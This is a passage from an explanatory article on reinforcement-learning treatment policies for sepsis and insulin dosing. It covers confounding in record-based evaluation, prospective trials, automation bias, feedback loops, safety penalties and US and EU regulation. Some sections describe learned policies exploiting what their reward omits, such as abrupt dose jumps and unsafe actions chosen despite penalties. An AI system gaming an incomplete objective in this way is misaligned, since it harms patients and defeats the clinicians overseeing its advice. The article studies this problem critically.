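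For a single decision, it is possible to separate the two things that this comparison mixes. Let *Y* be a patient's recorded outcome and $Y^{\pi}$ the outcome if the doctors had followed the policy. The two are equal when care agreed, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\text{agreed}]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\text{differed}]=\Big(\mathbb{E}[Y^{\pi}\mid\text{agreed}]-\mathbb{E}[Y^{\pi}\mid\text{differed}]\Big)+\mathbb{E}[Y^{\pi}-Y\mid\text{differed}]$$

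The term in large brackets is the difference there would be between the two groups if everyone had received the recommended treatment, so it reflects only differences between patients. The last term is the effect the recommended treatment would have had on those who did not get it. In the example this effect is zero, so the whole gap of about 22 percentage points comes from the term in brackets.

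Even a fair comparison would overstate the benefit to a hospital, because the policy doesn't help patients whose doctors already agree with it. If its advice would cut the death rate by 3 percentage points among the 340 patients whose care differed, the death rate in the whole group would fall by about 1 point.

Adjusting for difficulty removes the false benefit if the chart shows which patients are difficult, because the death rates within each row of the table are the same. Adjusting for an imperfect measure can leave most of it. Suppose a severity score classifies 80% of easy patients and 80% of difficult ones correctly. Among patients it labels easy, 7% die when care agreed with the policy and 24% when it differed. Among those it labels difficult, the rates are 21% and 38%. Adjusting for the score shrinks the gap from 22 points to 17, so about three quarters of the false benefit remains.

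Adjusting for severity at the start of the stay isn't enough either, because it misses patients who get worse later, as in Tan and colleagues' study. Adding later measurements to an ordinary regression can remove a real benefit from the estimate, because earlier treatment affected those measurements. The hourly weights in OVISS solve these problems if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome. The AI Clinician's plots of dose gaps have no such adjustment, so they are the weakest of the agreement results.

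The bias could also make the algorithm look worse. Doctors in the OVISS hospitals gave vasopressin to patients who had higher SOFA scores and were receiving more norepinephrine, so the patients who received the drug when the rule recommended it were often sicker. Any difference in severity that remained after adjustment could have hidden some benefit in the hours when they received it.

Testing a policy in more hospitals doesn't remove confounding by indication. Doctors in Boston, Pittsburgh and Seoul all treat difficult patients differently from easy ones. If an algorithm associates survival with the doses given to easy patients, patients who receive those doses will also survive more often in the next hospital. OVISS found the same direction of effect in three outside databases and VentPilot in one. These results make chance or a quirk of local record-keeping a less likely explanation,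 but confounding by indication remains as plausible as before.

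## Tests with clinicians and patients

Researchers can't fully tell from records whether patients who received the treatment a policy recommends did better because the advice was good or because those patients were easier to treat. To find out, researchers have to show doctors the advice and follow new patients.

Zhao's September 2026 review arranges the evidence for a policy as a ladder with six rungs. On the first four, researchers frame the decision, check whether the data can support a comparison, estimate the policy's value and look for conditions in which the estimate fails. The fifth is prospective studies, which follow new patients, and the sixth is monitoring after hospitals adopt the system. Evidence from a higher rung doesn't replace evidence from a lower one. Zhao concludes that the field is "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence".

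Prospective studies come in several forms, and each adds something that records lack:

| Study | Who sees the advice | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody treating the patient | Whether the system works on live data and current patients | Whether doctors would follow it and patients would benefit |
| Simulated cases | Doctors, with no patient at risk | How advice changes prescriptions, and whether doctors catch dangerous advice | Effects on patients |
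| Supervised use | The treating doctor, who can refuse it | Whether it fits ward routine, and any obvious harm | How the same patients would have done without it |
| Randomized trial | Doctors of a randomly selected group | The difference it makes to the chosen outcome | Whether that outcome was the right one |

Running a system silently, with its advice hidden from clinicians, can expose faults that are hard to see in old data. For example, a live system has to wait for laboratory results that appeared in the AI Clinician's records before they would have been available. But the patients still receive the treatment their doctors choose, so any estimate of benefit depends on off-policy evaluation. Only random assignment removes confounding by indication. It makes the patients treated with and without the system equally ill on average, even in ways that nobody recorded.

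Zhao also describes micro-randomized trials, which suit phone apps. Several times a day, the app might choose at random whether to suggest a walk, and researchers compare what people do next. Each person supplies many comparisons, so researchers can see the effect of a single decision. But randomizing this often would be unethical for a high-risk treatment such as a vasopressor.

### The AI Clinician at the bedside

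In October 2018 Imperial BRC (2018), the London research centre behind the AI Clinician, announced that the next step was a trial in British hospitals. The team planned to begin with a silent study, XP1. According to TrialX's registry summary, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the system would first run in two hospital groups without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. In a second stage, doctors would see the advice and judge whether it was acceptable. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of only 15.

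The next study, XP2, was to put the system on computers beside real patients in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a target of 64 doctors and patients in total and describes the study as preparation for a large randomized trial. It excludes patients with limits on their treatment, such as those who are not to receive vasopressors. This is sensible because the policy has no information about these patients' wishes, but the study therefore can't show how the system would handle them.

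XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists its status as unknown, with no update since the planned start date. A search in December 2026 found no published results from either study.

### How advice changes prescriptions

The same team has published experiments on how doctors respond to such advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for patients shown on a screen. After four practice cases, each doctor saw 12 more. The screen always showed the patient's data, and in some cases it also showed the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements on which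 the patient was closest to the average for the cluster in which the system had placed them.

The table shows how far prescriptions moved, in either direction, from those of doctors who saw only the data:

| Added information | Fluid, ml per hour | p | Vasopressor, µg/kg/min | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
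| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI recommendation influenced doctors, and adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Whether the AI influenced them more than their peers did is less clear, because the shifts are similar and the p-values compare each row only with the data-only group. Different doctors also treated the same patient under each condition, so ordinary disagreement between doctors contributes to every figure.

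Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average, and these ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what doctors prescribe. With the advice, doctors' doses became more similar when the recommended dose was lower than usual, but more varied when it was higher.

Nobody knows the correct doses for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the changes were improvements. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues avoided this problem in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) by inventing some plainly dangerous advice. They put 38 doctors in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients, and for two of them the supposed AI recommended an extreme overdose or underdose.

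Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's main figure for unsafe recommendations, 92%, also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Doctors would have let about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead without asking for one. They had no time pressure, they knew the system had not been tested prospectively, and the errors were large. They might miss more in a busy unit if the errors were small.

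### Insulin dosing in Shanghai

Research on insulin dosing has come closer to completing these steps. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system developed from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. One neural network learned to predict how a patient's blood glucose would respond to insulin. A second learned a dosing policy by treating patients simulated by the first, with a penalty for departing from the doses doctors had chosen.

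The team first compared the system with 15 doctors on the records of 40 patients, using a specialist panel's doses as the reference. The system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. For patients at another hospital, specialists who did not know the source of each plan preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65% of comparisons. The team then connected the system to live hospital records, and doctors reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside before using any of them.

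Finally, 16 patients received doses recommended by the system for up to five days, and a doctor confirmed each change. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24. The share of time in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

These results show that the system was usable, and they revealed no obvious danger. They don't show that it was better than ordinary care, because there was no control group. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, and they ate standard meals while staff adjusted their insulin. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues estimated that doctors' own adjustments would lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from about 11 mmol/L, which is the same fall they later observed in the trial.

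Another study from the same hospital makes it still harder to credit reinforcement learning. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used XGBoost, which learned from past prescriptions to predict insulin doses, with no reward. In 23 patients treated for a week, again without a control group, average glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L.

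A randomized trial followed, but it apparently tested the XGBoost system. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, cite Chen and colleagues' paper for their algorithm. They assigned 149 patients at three Shanghai hospitals to either the system or senior specialists for five days. Glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). They had decided in advance to accept the system if the interval ruled out a loss of 6 points or more. It did, but it also includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the system was better.

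*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomized trials, all published between 2020 and 2025, from a search up to July 24, 2026. Reinforcement learning is not among the types of system it lists, so most of the evidence from patients for a learned insulin policy still comes from the 16 people in Shanghai.

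### Why glucose is an easier target than sepsis

RL-DITR receives a reward for every glucose reading, and staff take seven readings a day. The reward formula it uses, in its usual form, gives a maximum of +1 when glucose is about 6.2 mmol/L and zero at 3.9 and 10.0, the ends of the target range. The reward drops straight to −1 below 3.9, because low glucose is dangerous within minutes. On the high side, it reaches −1 at about 12.

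The effect of an insulin dose is usually visible within hours, in the next few glucose readings. Meals and illness also affect glucose, but the hospital controlled the meals, and the trial excluded patients with acute complications of diabetes. In sepsis, blood pressure responds just as quickly to a vasopressor but is a poor measure of recovery, and survival may not be known for weeks.

Doctors also largely agree on the target range for patients like those in Shanghai, so a specialist panel could provide reference doses, which no panel could do for fluid in septic shock.

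Ying and colleagues planned a trial of 142 patients. By comparison, if OVISS, the rule for starting vasopressin, cut deaths from 41% to 36%, as its retrospective odds ratio implies, a trial would need about 3,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The number rises steeply for smaller effects.

### The doctor and the system together

A trial of advice doesn't test the learned policy alone, because doctors can ignore or alter what it recommends. Zhao calls the result a joint human–AI policy. In its simplest form, it is

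$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(a\mid s)=q(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\big(1-q(s)\big)\,\pi_{\text{own}}(a\mid s)$$

Here π is the learned policy, $q(s)$ is the probability that the doctor accepts its advice in state *s*, and $\pi_{\text{own}}$ is what the doctor does after rejecting it. Off-policy evaluation of the learned policy assumes that $q(s) = 1$ in every state. In practice, doctors are most likely to refuse advice that differs from what they would have done, and a better policy would have to improve outcomes through that same advice. Even when doctors refuse the advice, seeing it can change the dose they choose.

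A system may therefore have a high adoption rate but change few decisions. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 700 match what the doctor would have done. If doctors accept all of those and half of the other 300, adoption is 85%, but only 150 doses have changed. If rejecting the other 150 also halves the benefit of the OVISS rule to 2.5 percentage points, the trial needs about 12,000 patients instead of 3,000.

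Rodrigues and colleagues' review includes a trial of ABC4D, an insulin calculator that adapts to its user. People accepted 78.7% of its recommendations, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary calculator, and their glucose did not improve. The trial tested whether giving people the calculator helps, which is what a health service would want to know. It can't show whether the adaptive doses would have worked if people had taken them.

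How much AI advice helps can also depend on who uses it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) had eight clinicians work through 40 patient records. AI advice with explanations made junior doctors' insulin doses more accurate but barely changed senior doctors' accuracy. A trial that tests only senior specialists could therefore miss a benefit on wards where junior doctors do most of the prescribing.

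If the same doctors treat both groups, they may learn from the system's advice and apply it to patients in the control group, who are supposed to receive ordinary care. Researchers can avoid this by randomizing whole units instead of individual patients, but patients in the same unit tend to resemble each other, so the trial has to be larger.

The system can also fail in ways that don't show up in the records. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it.

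### Trials in septic shock

A search on December 6, 2026 found no randomized trial showing that a treatment policy learned from records by reinforcement learning improves survival. The search could have missed one because it did not query trial registries directly or look separately for ventilation trials, including any of VentPilot. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a review from November 2026, concludes that any treatment recommendation from AI needs a randomized test.

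The OVISS team plans to use its model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. Another trial, CASPER-Pilot, is testing the timing of vasopressin without a learned policy. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a plan to randomize 300 patients to two groups. Doctors get a computer prompt to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is between 10 and 20 micrograms a minute in one group, and between 20 and 35 in the other.

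For an 80-kilogram patient, the OVISS rule's median starting point is 16 micrograms a minute and the clinicians' is about 30, so the difference between the two groups is roughly the change that the rule would make. If earlier vasopressin helps, a simple threshold might provide much of the benefit, and a trial of OVISS would have to compare the rule with that threshold. But CASPER-Pilot is unlikely to show whether earlier vasopressin helps, because its primary aim, according to MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients*, is to find out whether the prompts produce two groups with different timing.

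### A trial still needs an endpoint

A randomized trial can show whether a policy achieves the outcome that researchers chose, but not whether that outcome was a good choice. Ying and colleagues measured time in the glucose range over five days. That is a reasonable goal for patients admitted for poor glucose control, but the measurement doesn't show whether they will have fewer heart attacks or keep their sight.

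Even a widely accepted target can be wrong for other patients. The NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, randomly assigned about 6,100 intensive care patients to tight or conventional glucose control. Tight control lowered glucose as intended, so the trial would have counted as a success if glucose had been the only endpoint. But 27.5% of the patients under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the conventional group.

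Survival is a safer endpoint, but it doesn't measure how survivors live. Researchers running a trial can ask them, though they have to decide beforehand how to weigh the answers against deaths.

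## How errors reach patients and what can stop them

Very few patients have received treatment recommended by a policy learned from records, so most of what researchers know about possible harm comes from re-examining data, from simulations and from other hospital software. A reward can omit something patients need. An algorithm can attribute the effects of severe illness to treatment, make firm recommendations based on a handful of patients, or learn from care that doctors no longer give.

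### Sudden changes of dose

The body clears norepinephrine within minutes, so staff raise and lower the dose gradually. Sudden dose changes can make blood pressure collapse if the dose drops, or push it dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm if the dose rises. The usual sepsis rewards are based on survival, SOFA and lactate, and don't account for how steady the dosing is. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, adapted one of Raghu and colleagues' systems and compared its advice with the clinicians' doses for 2,160 test patients. They counted the patients whose dose jumped from zero to the top level, or back, between consecutive windows. They then trained a modified policy that included the change in dose in the state and penalized the largest jumps.

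| Policy | Patients with such a jump | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.6% | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 35% | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 7.9% | 8.07 |

Choosing by average score would have selected the policy with by far the most jumps. The modified policy kept only about a quarter of the estimated gain over the clinicians and still put three times as many patients through a jump. Jumps are most dangerous for patients who depend on the drug to keep their blood pressure up.

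### Too little treatment for the sickest

Confounding by indication mainly harms severely ill patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented patients, the policy of treating nobody caused 45 extra deaths, 40 of them among the severely ill.

Doctors might see a man with mottled skin and failing kidneys and start a vasopressor at once. If his chart doesn't yet show how ill he is, the algorithm groups him with healthier patients who did well without the drug and recommends waiting. The policy's average score would not reveal the mistake, because off-policy evaluation relies on the same incomplete records.

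### Advice based on six patients

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code, using 20,090 admissions, and looked for advice that would surprise a doctor. In one case, a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery was doing well about 20 hours into her stay, and her doctors had largely stopped her fluids and vasopressor. Earlier notes recorded signs of fluid in her lungs. The policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid over four hours and a moderate dose of vasopressor. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave no vasopressor and 30 millilitres of fluid, just enough to keep the drip open.

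Only six patients in that state had received the recommended doses, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the common treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If the recommended doses were no better than the common treatment, there would still be a 60% chance that all six patients would survive.

Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where doctors had least often chosen the action the policy recommended. These states made up 26% of the decision points in the training data. On average, the recommended action appeared 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the most common action. In 99 of the states, doctors' most common choice was to give no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87, often at a high dose.

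An average score can hide this problem because the lucky survivors also raise the policy's estimated value. In the bypass case, the patient at risk needed hardly any treatment. People with unusual illnesses, or from groups with few records, are also at risk because there are fewer patients like them to learn from.

### Records of old practice

The AI Clinician's training data end in 2012, and in the early years they cover, many doctors treated shock with dopamine. SOAP II, a large trial published in 2010, found abnormal heart rhythms in 24% of patients on dopamine and 12% on norepinephrine. Sepsis studies usually convert vasopressor doses to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine, so the estimated value of a given dose may include harm from dopamine, which patients now seldom receive. As a result, a patient today could get too little norepinephrine.

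According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally aimed for the same minimum blood pressure in every sepsis patient, but a single target increasingly looks wrong.

The average score will not show the problem if the test patients are drawn at random from the same records, because those patients received the same old care. Zhao recommends also splitting the data by date, so that researchers test a policy on patients treated later than those it learned from. Patients are most at risk in hospitals whose practice has changed the most.

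### Groups that received worse care

An algorithm can also learn from past neglect. Suppose a drug works equally well in two groups of patients. In both groups, 85% survive with prompt treatment, 78% survive without the drug, and only 75% survive if the drug is given too late, because its risks then outweigh its benefits.

In one group, 90% of treated patients get the drug promptly, so 84% of the treated survive and the algorithm recommends the drug. In the other group, only 20% of treated patients get it promptly, perhaps because of language barriers or crowded hospitals, and 77% of the treated survive. Unless the data show whether treatment was prompt or late, the algorithm recommends withholding the drug from the second group. These patients needed the drug sooner, which would have saved seven more in every hundred than no treatment.

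If the second group makes up a tenth of all patients, this lowers average survival by 0.7 percentage points, which few evaluations could detect. In an evaluation with the same gap in its data, withholding the drug would even look like an improvement. Zhao therefore asks for results by group, with their uncertainty, and warns that a noisy finding of equal results is not evidence of equal benefit. He also notes that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit researchers observe in that group, which then seems to justify giving it less again.

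### When a system learns from its own advice

Any policy can start this kind of loop once doctors follow it and researchers train the next version on the new records. Suppose 1,000 patients a year reach some state, and doctors give 900 of them dose A and 100 dose B. True survival is 80% with A and 84% with B, but by bad luck only 78 of the first 100 patients on B survive, so the system recommends A for everyone.

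If doctors follow this advice for nine in ten of the patients who would have received B, next year's records will contain 990 patients on A and 10 on B. The next model will have a precise estimate for A but almost no data on B. A conservative algorithm would exclude B because so few patients received it.

Meanwhile, the usual checks look better. Doctors' agreement with the policy has risen from 90% to 99%, the effective sample size is larger and the confidence interval is narrower. These results are accurate for A, but they don't show whether B is better. Even if researchers knew A's survival rate exactly, they would need about 660 patients on B for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Accumulating that many patients would have taken nearly seven years before the system arrived and would take 66 years now.

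The remaining cases can also mislead. Doctors are most likely to reject the advice when a patient looks worse than the chart suggests, and those patients die more often. This makes rejecting the advice look dangerous in the new records, so the next model trained on them recommends the same dose with more confidence.

Hospitals can weaken the loop by recording what the system advised, whether the doctor saw the advice and any reason for rejecting it. Those records alone don't supply the missing comparisons, so doctors also have to keep giving some patients dose B, ideally by random assignment when they consider both doses reasonable.

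### Penalties and hard limits

Researchers can try to prevent dangerous advice by subtracting points for it or by removing it from the list of possible actions. The AI Clinician originally had no such rules. Yan Jia, a safety researcher at the University of York, identified this as a hazard because nothing hard-coded would stop the system from making obviously dangerous decisions, according to the university's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022).

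Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four such decisions in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a joint study by York and Imperial College London. Two use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
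| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure 55 or less, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, high central venous pressure | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for each unsafe decision in the training data. The new version would have made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

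That is a modest result for decisions the researchers had called obviously dangerous. A hard limit that removed those doses from the system's options would have prevented all of them.

The algorithm may choose a penalized action if the estimated gain in survival is large enough. If survival still earned +100 points and death −100, as in the original system, a 30-point penalty would cancel out a gain of 15 percentage points in survival. In an earlier example, all five patients given an unusual dose survived, compared with 80% of those given the usual one. That apparent advantage of 20 percentage points is worth 40 points, enough to outweigh the penalty. Grouping patients can weaken the penalty further. If only a fifth of the patients in a cluster have a pressure below 55, leaving the whole cluster untreated incurs an average penalty of 6 points per decision.

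Festor and colleagues conclude that the safer version performs nearly as well, with an estimated value of 90 against 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. These figures are hard to believe. With rewards of plus and minus 100, a value of 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died, and 99.5 would mean that almost none would die under the original policy. The study did not test whether patients did better when doctors avoided the four decisions.

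Hard limits also have drawbacks, because doctors sometimes break such rules for good reasons. They deliberately keep blood pressure high after some brain haemorrhages, and they may leave low pressure untreated in a patient who is dying or otherwise fairly well. In the York and Imperial data, doctors more often left low pressure alone when SOFA and lactate were low. Doctors therefore need a quick way to override a fixed limit, and somebody has to revise the limit as medical opinion changes. Fixed limits also cover only the hazards that researchers thought to list, so a slightly wrong dose given to thousands of patients would break none of these four rules.

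The AI Clinician shares this problem with other AI systems that learn from an incomplete measure of what people want. The University of York compares it with programs that learn to play chess or drive, whose behaviour also depends on their rewards. Unlike winning in chess, survival is only part of the aim of medical care. Zhao writes that a policy can exploit whatever its reward omits and still be mathematically optimal. He cites a similar failure in health-care risk scores, which reproduced racial disparities because they used the cost of care as a proxy for patients' needs.

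### Watching simulated patients

Ji and colleagues found the bypass case with a method that involves doctors before anyone uses the system. The method selects patients for whom the policy recommends unusually aggressive treatment or predicts an unusually good outcome. It then uses the model to simulate what would happen to each patient under the policy, and compares this with the patient's real notes.

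In all five simulations, a man who had collapsed with pneumonia was still alive after 90 days. But his notes showed that he had advanced lung cancer. He, his family and his doctors had chosen comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. The state did not include the tumour, and the policy's cautious use of fluid and vasopressor could not have cured it.

In two of the bypass patient's simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. Doctors would take a patient off the drug and watch her before discharge. Ji and colleagues found that the patient left on a vasopressor in 53% of all simulations that ended in discharge and survival, compared with 4.9% of the real records.

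They traced this partly to how the AI Clinician's developers had prepared the data. The records stop after 20 windows, and the code then moves every remaining patient directly to survival or death. The model therefore learned that a critically ill patient on high doses might reach one of those outcomes four hours later. Komorowski and colleagues' check on the length of simulated stays did not reveal the problem because it compared only the averages, which matched.

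The method depends on a doctor noticing that something looks wrong. But a confounded model can produce believable patient courses, and a new treatment that is better might look suspicious. One of the two selection rules selects only advice that is more aggressive than usual, so it would miss a policy that undertreats a neglected group.

### Several options, or none

A system could list every dose whose estimated value is close to the best instead of recommending only one. For the bypass patient, the unusual doses have an estimated value of 100 before discounting, based on six survivors, and the common treatment has a value of 84. With a margin of 20 points, the doctor would see both and could choose the gentler one. But the list depends on the same estimates, so a useful drug may be left off if confounding makes it look 30 points worse than it is.

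The system could also decline to give advice. Zhao argues that uncertainty should change what a system does, for instance by making it defer to a doctor or ask for another test. A rule requiring at least 20 records behind each recommendation would have blocked the advice for the bypass patient. Withholding advice in all 100 states that Ji and colleagues examined would affect about a quarter of decision points. Patients with few similar cases in the records would get the least help, and confounded advice backed by thousands of records would still be given.

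### The doctor as the last check

Doctors can see things that the data omit. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that nobody can record electronically. Without such data, a system may advise more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

However, doctors don't always reject bad advice. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, defines automation bias in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA adds that the bias grows in urgent situations, when there is too little time to consider other information.

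Experiments have found that doctors can be much less accurate when an AI's suggestion is wrong. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Doctors did much better in the Imperial simulation described earlier, but the unsafe advice was extreme and the doctors were not under time pressure.

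Doctors may also be most open to AI advice when it is hardest to check. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* describes how five clinicians responded to a sepsis case. They were sceptical of AI for routine first steps but more receptive for complex decisions such as choosing a vasopressor. Five people can't establish a pattern, but this one would be worrying because doctors can check routine advice against a protocol, while complex decisions may have no agreed answer.

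### Monitoring after release

Hospitals can adopt software before independent researchers have tested it properly. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system that predicts sepsis but does not recommend treatment. Independent validation found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

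A treatment policy is harder to check than a warning system, whose predictions eventually turn out right or wrong, because nobody learns how a patient would have done on another dose. Changes in mortality also take many patients to detect. If mortality rose from 20% to 22% after a hospital adopted a system, the hospital would need about 6,500 patients from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Even then, something other than the system, such as a bad flu season, might have caused it.

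Zhao also suggests tracking the recommended actions, overrides, data quality and results for each group of patients, with a plan for withdrawing the system if these change substantially. These signals arrive sooner but are ambiguous. For example, doctors may override a system less often because its advice has improved or because they have stopped checking it.

### Regulation in the United States

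The FDA issued its current guidance on January 29, 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it explains which decision software the agency treats as a medical device. Software for health professionals falls outside that definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
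3. It supports the professional's judgement and does not direct a specific treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of the advice independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A system that recommends vasopressor doses would probably fail at least the last two criteria, because it gives a specific dose for an urgent decision. In the FDA's view, time-critical software cannot meet the fourth criterion because the user is unlikely to have time for a proper review. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. But a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several possible intravenous fluids can fall outside the definition of a device.

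The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This does not apply to urgent decisions, but the law firm Covington notes in its analysis, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), that the guidance does not define how urgent a decision has to be to be excluded. A developer might argue that advice on fluids, updated every four hours, leaves a doctor enough time. The guidance also doesn't specify what evidence of benefit a learned treatment policy would need.

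### Regulation in the European Union

European medical device law already applies to software that informs treatment decisions. It generally requires an outside assessment, and it puts software in the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, including AI medical devices that need such an assessment. The Act requires human oversight and specifically mentions automation bias as part of that requirement. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs, the feedback loop described above.

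These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them until August 2, 2028. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption could discourage developers from updating old systems when medical practice changes.

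The same regulation lets developers and hospitals use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. Hospitals that do this must follow strict safeguards, but the permission does not create a new duty for them to look for bias.

The rules for medical AI may change again. Manufacturers wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, but their trade association, MedTech Europe, notes in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that medical devices did not get the exemption granted to industrial AI. The July regulation does require the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it can limit duties that device law already covers. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Taylor Wessing, describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law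 the main framework.
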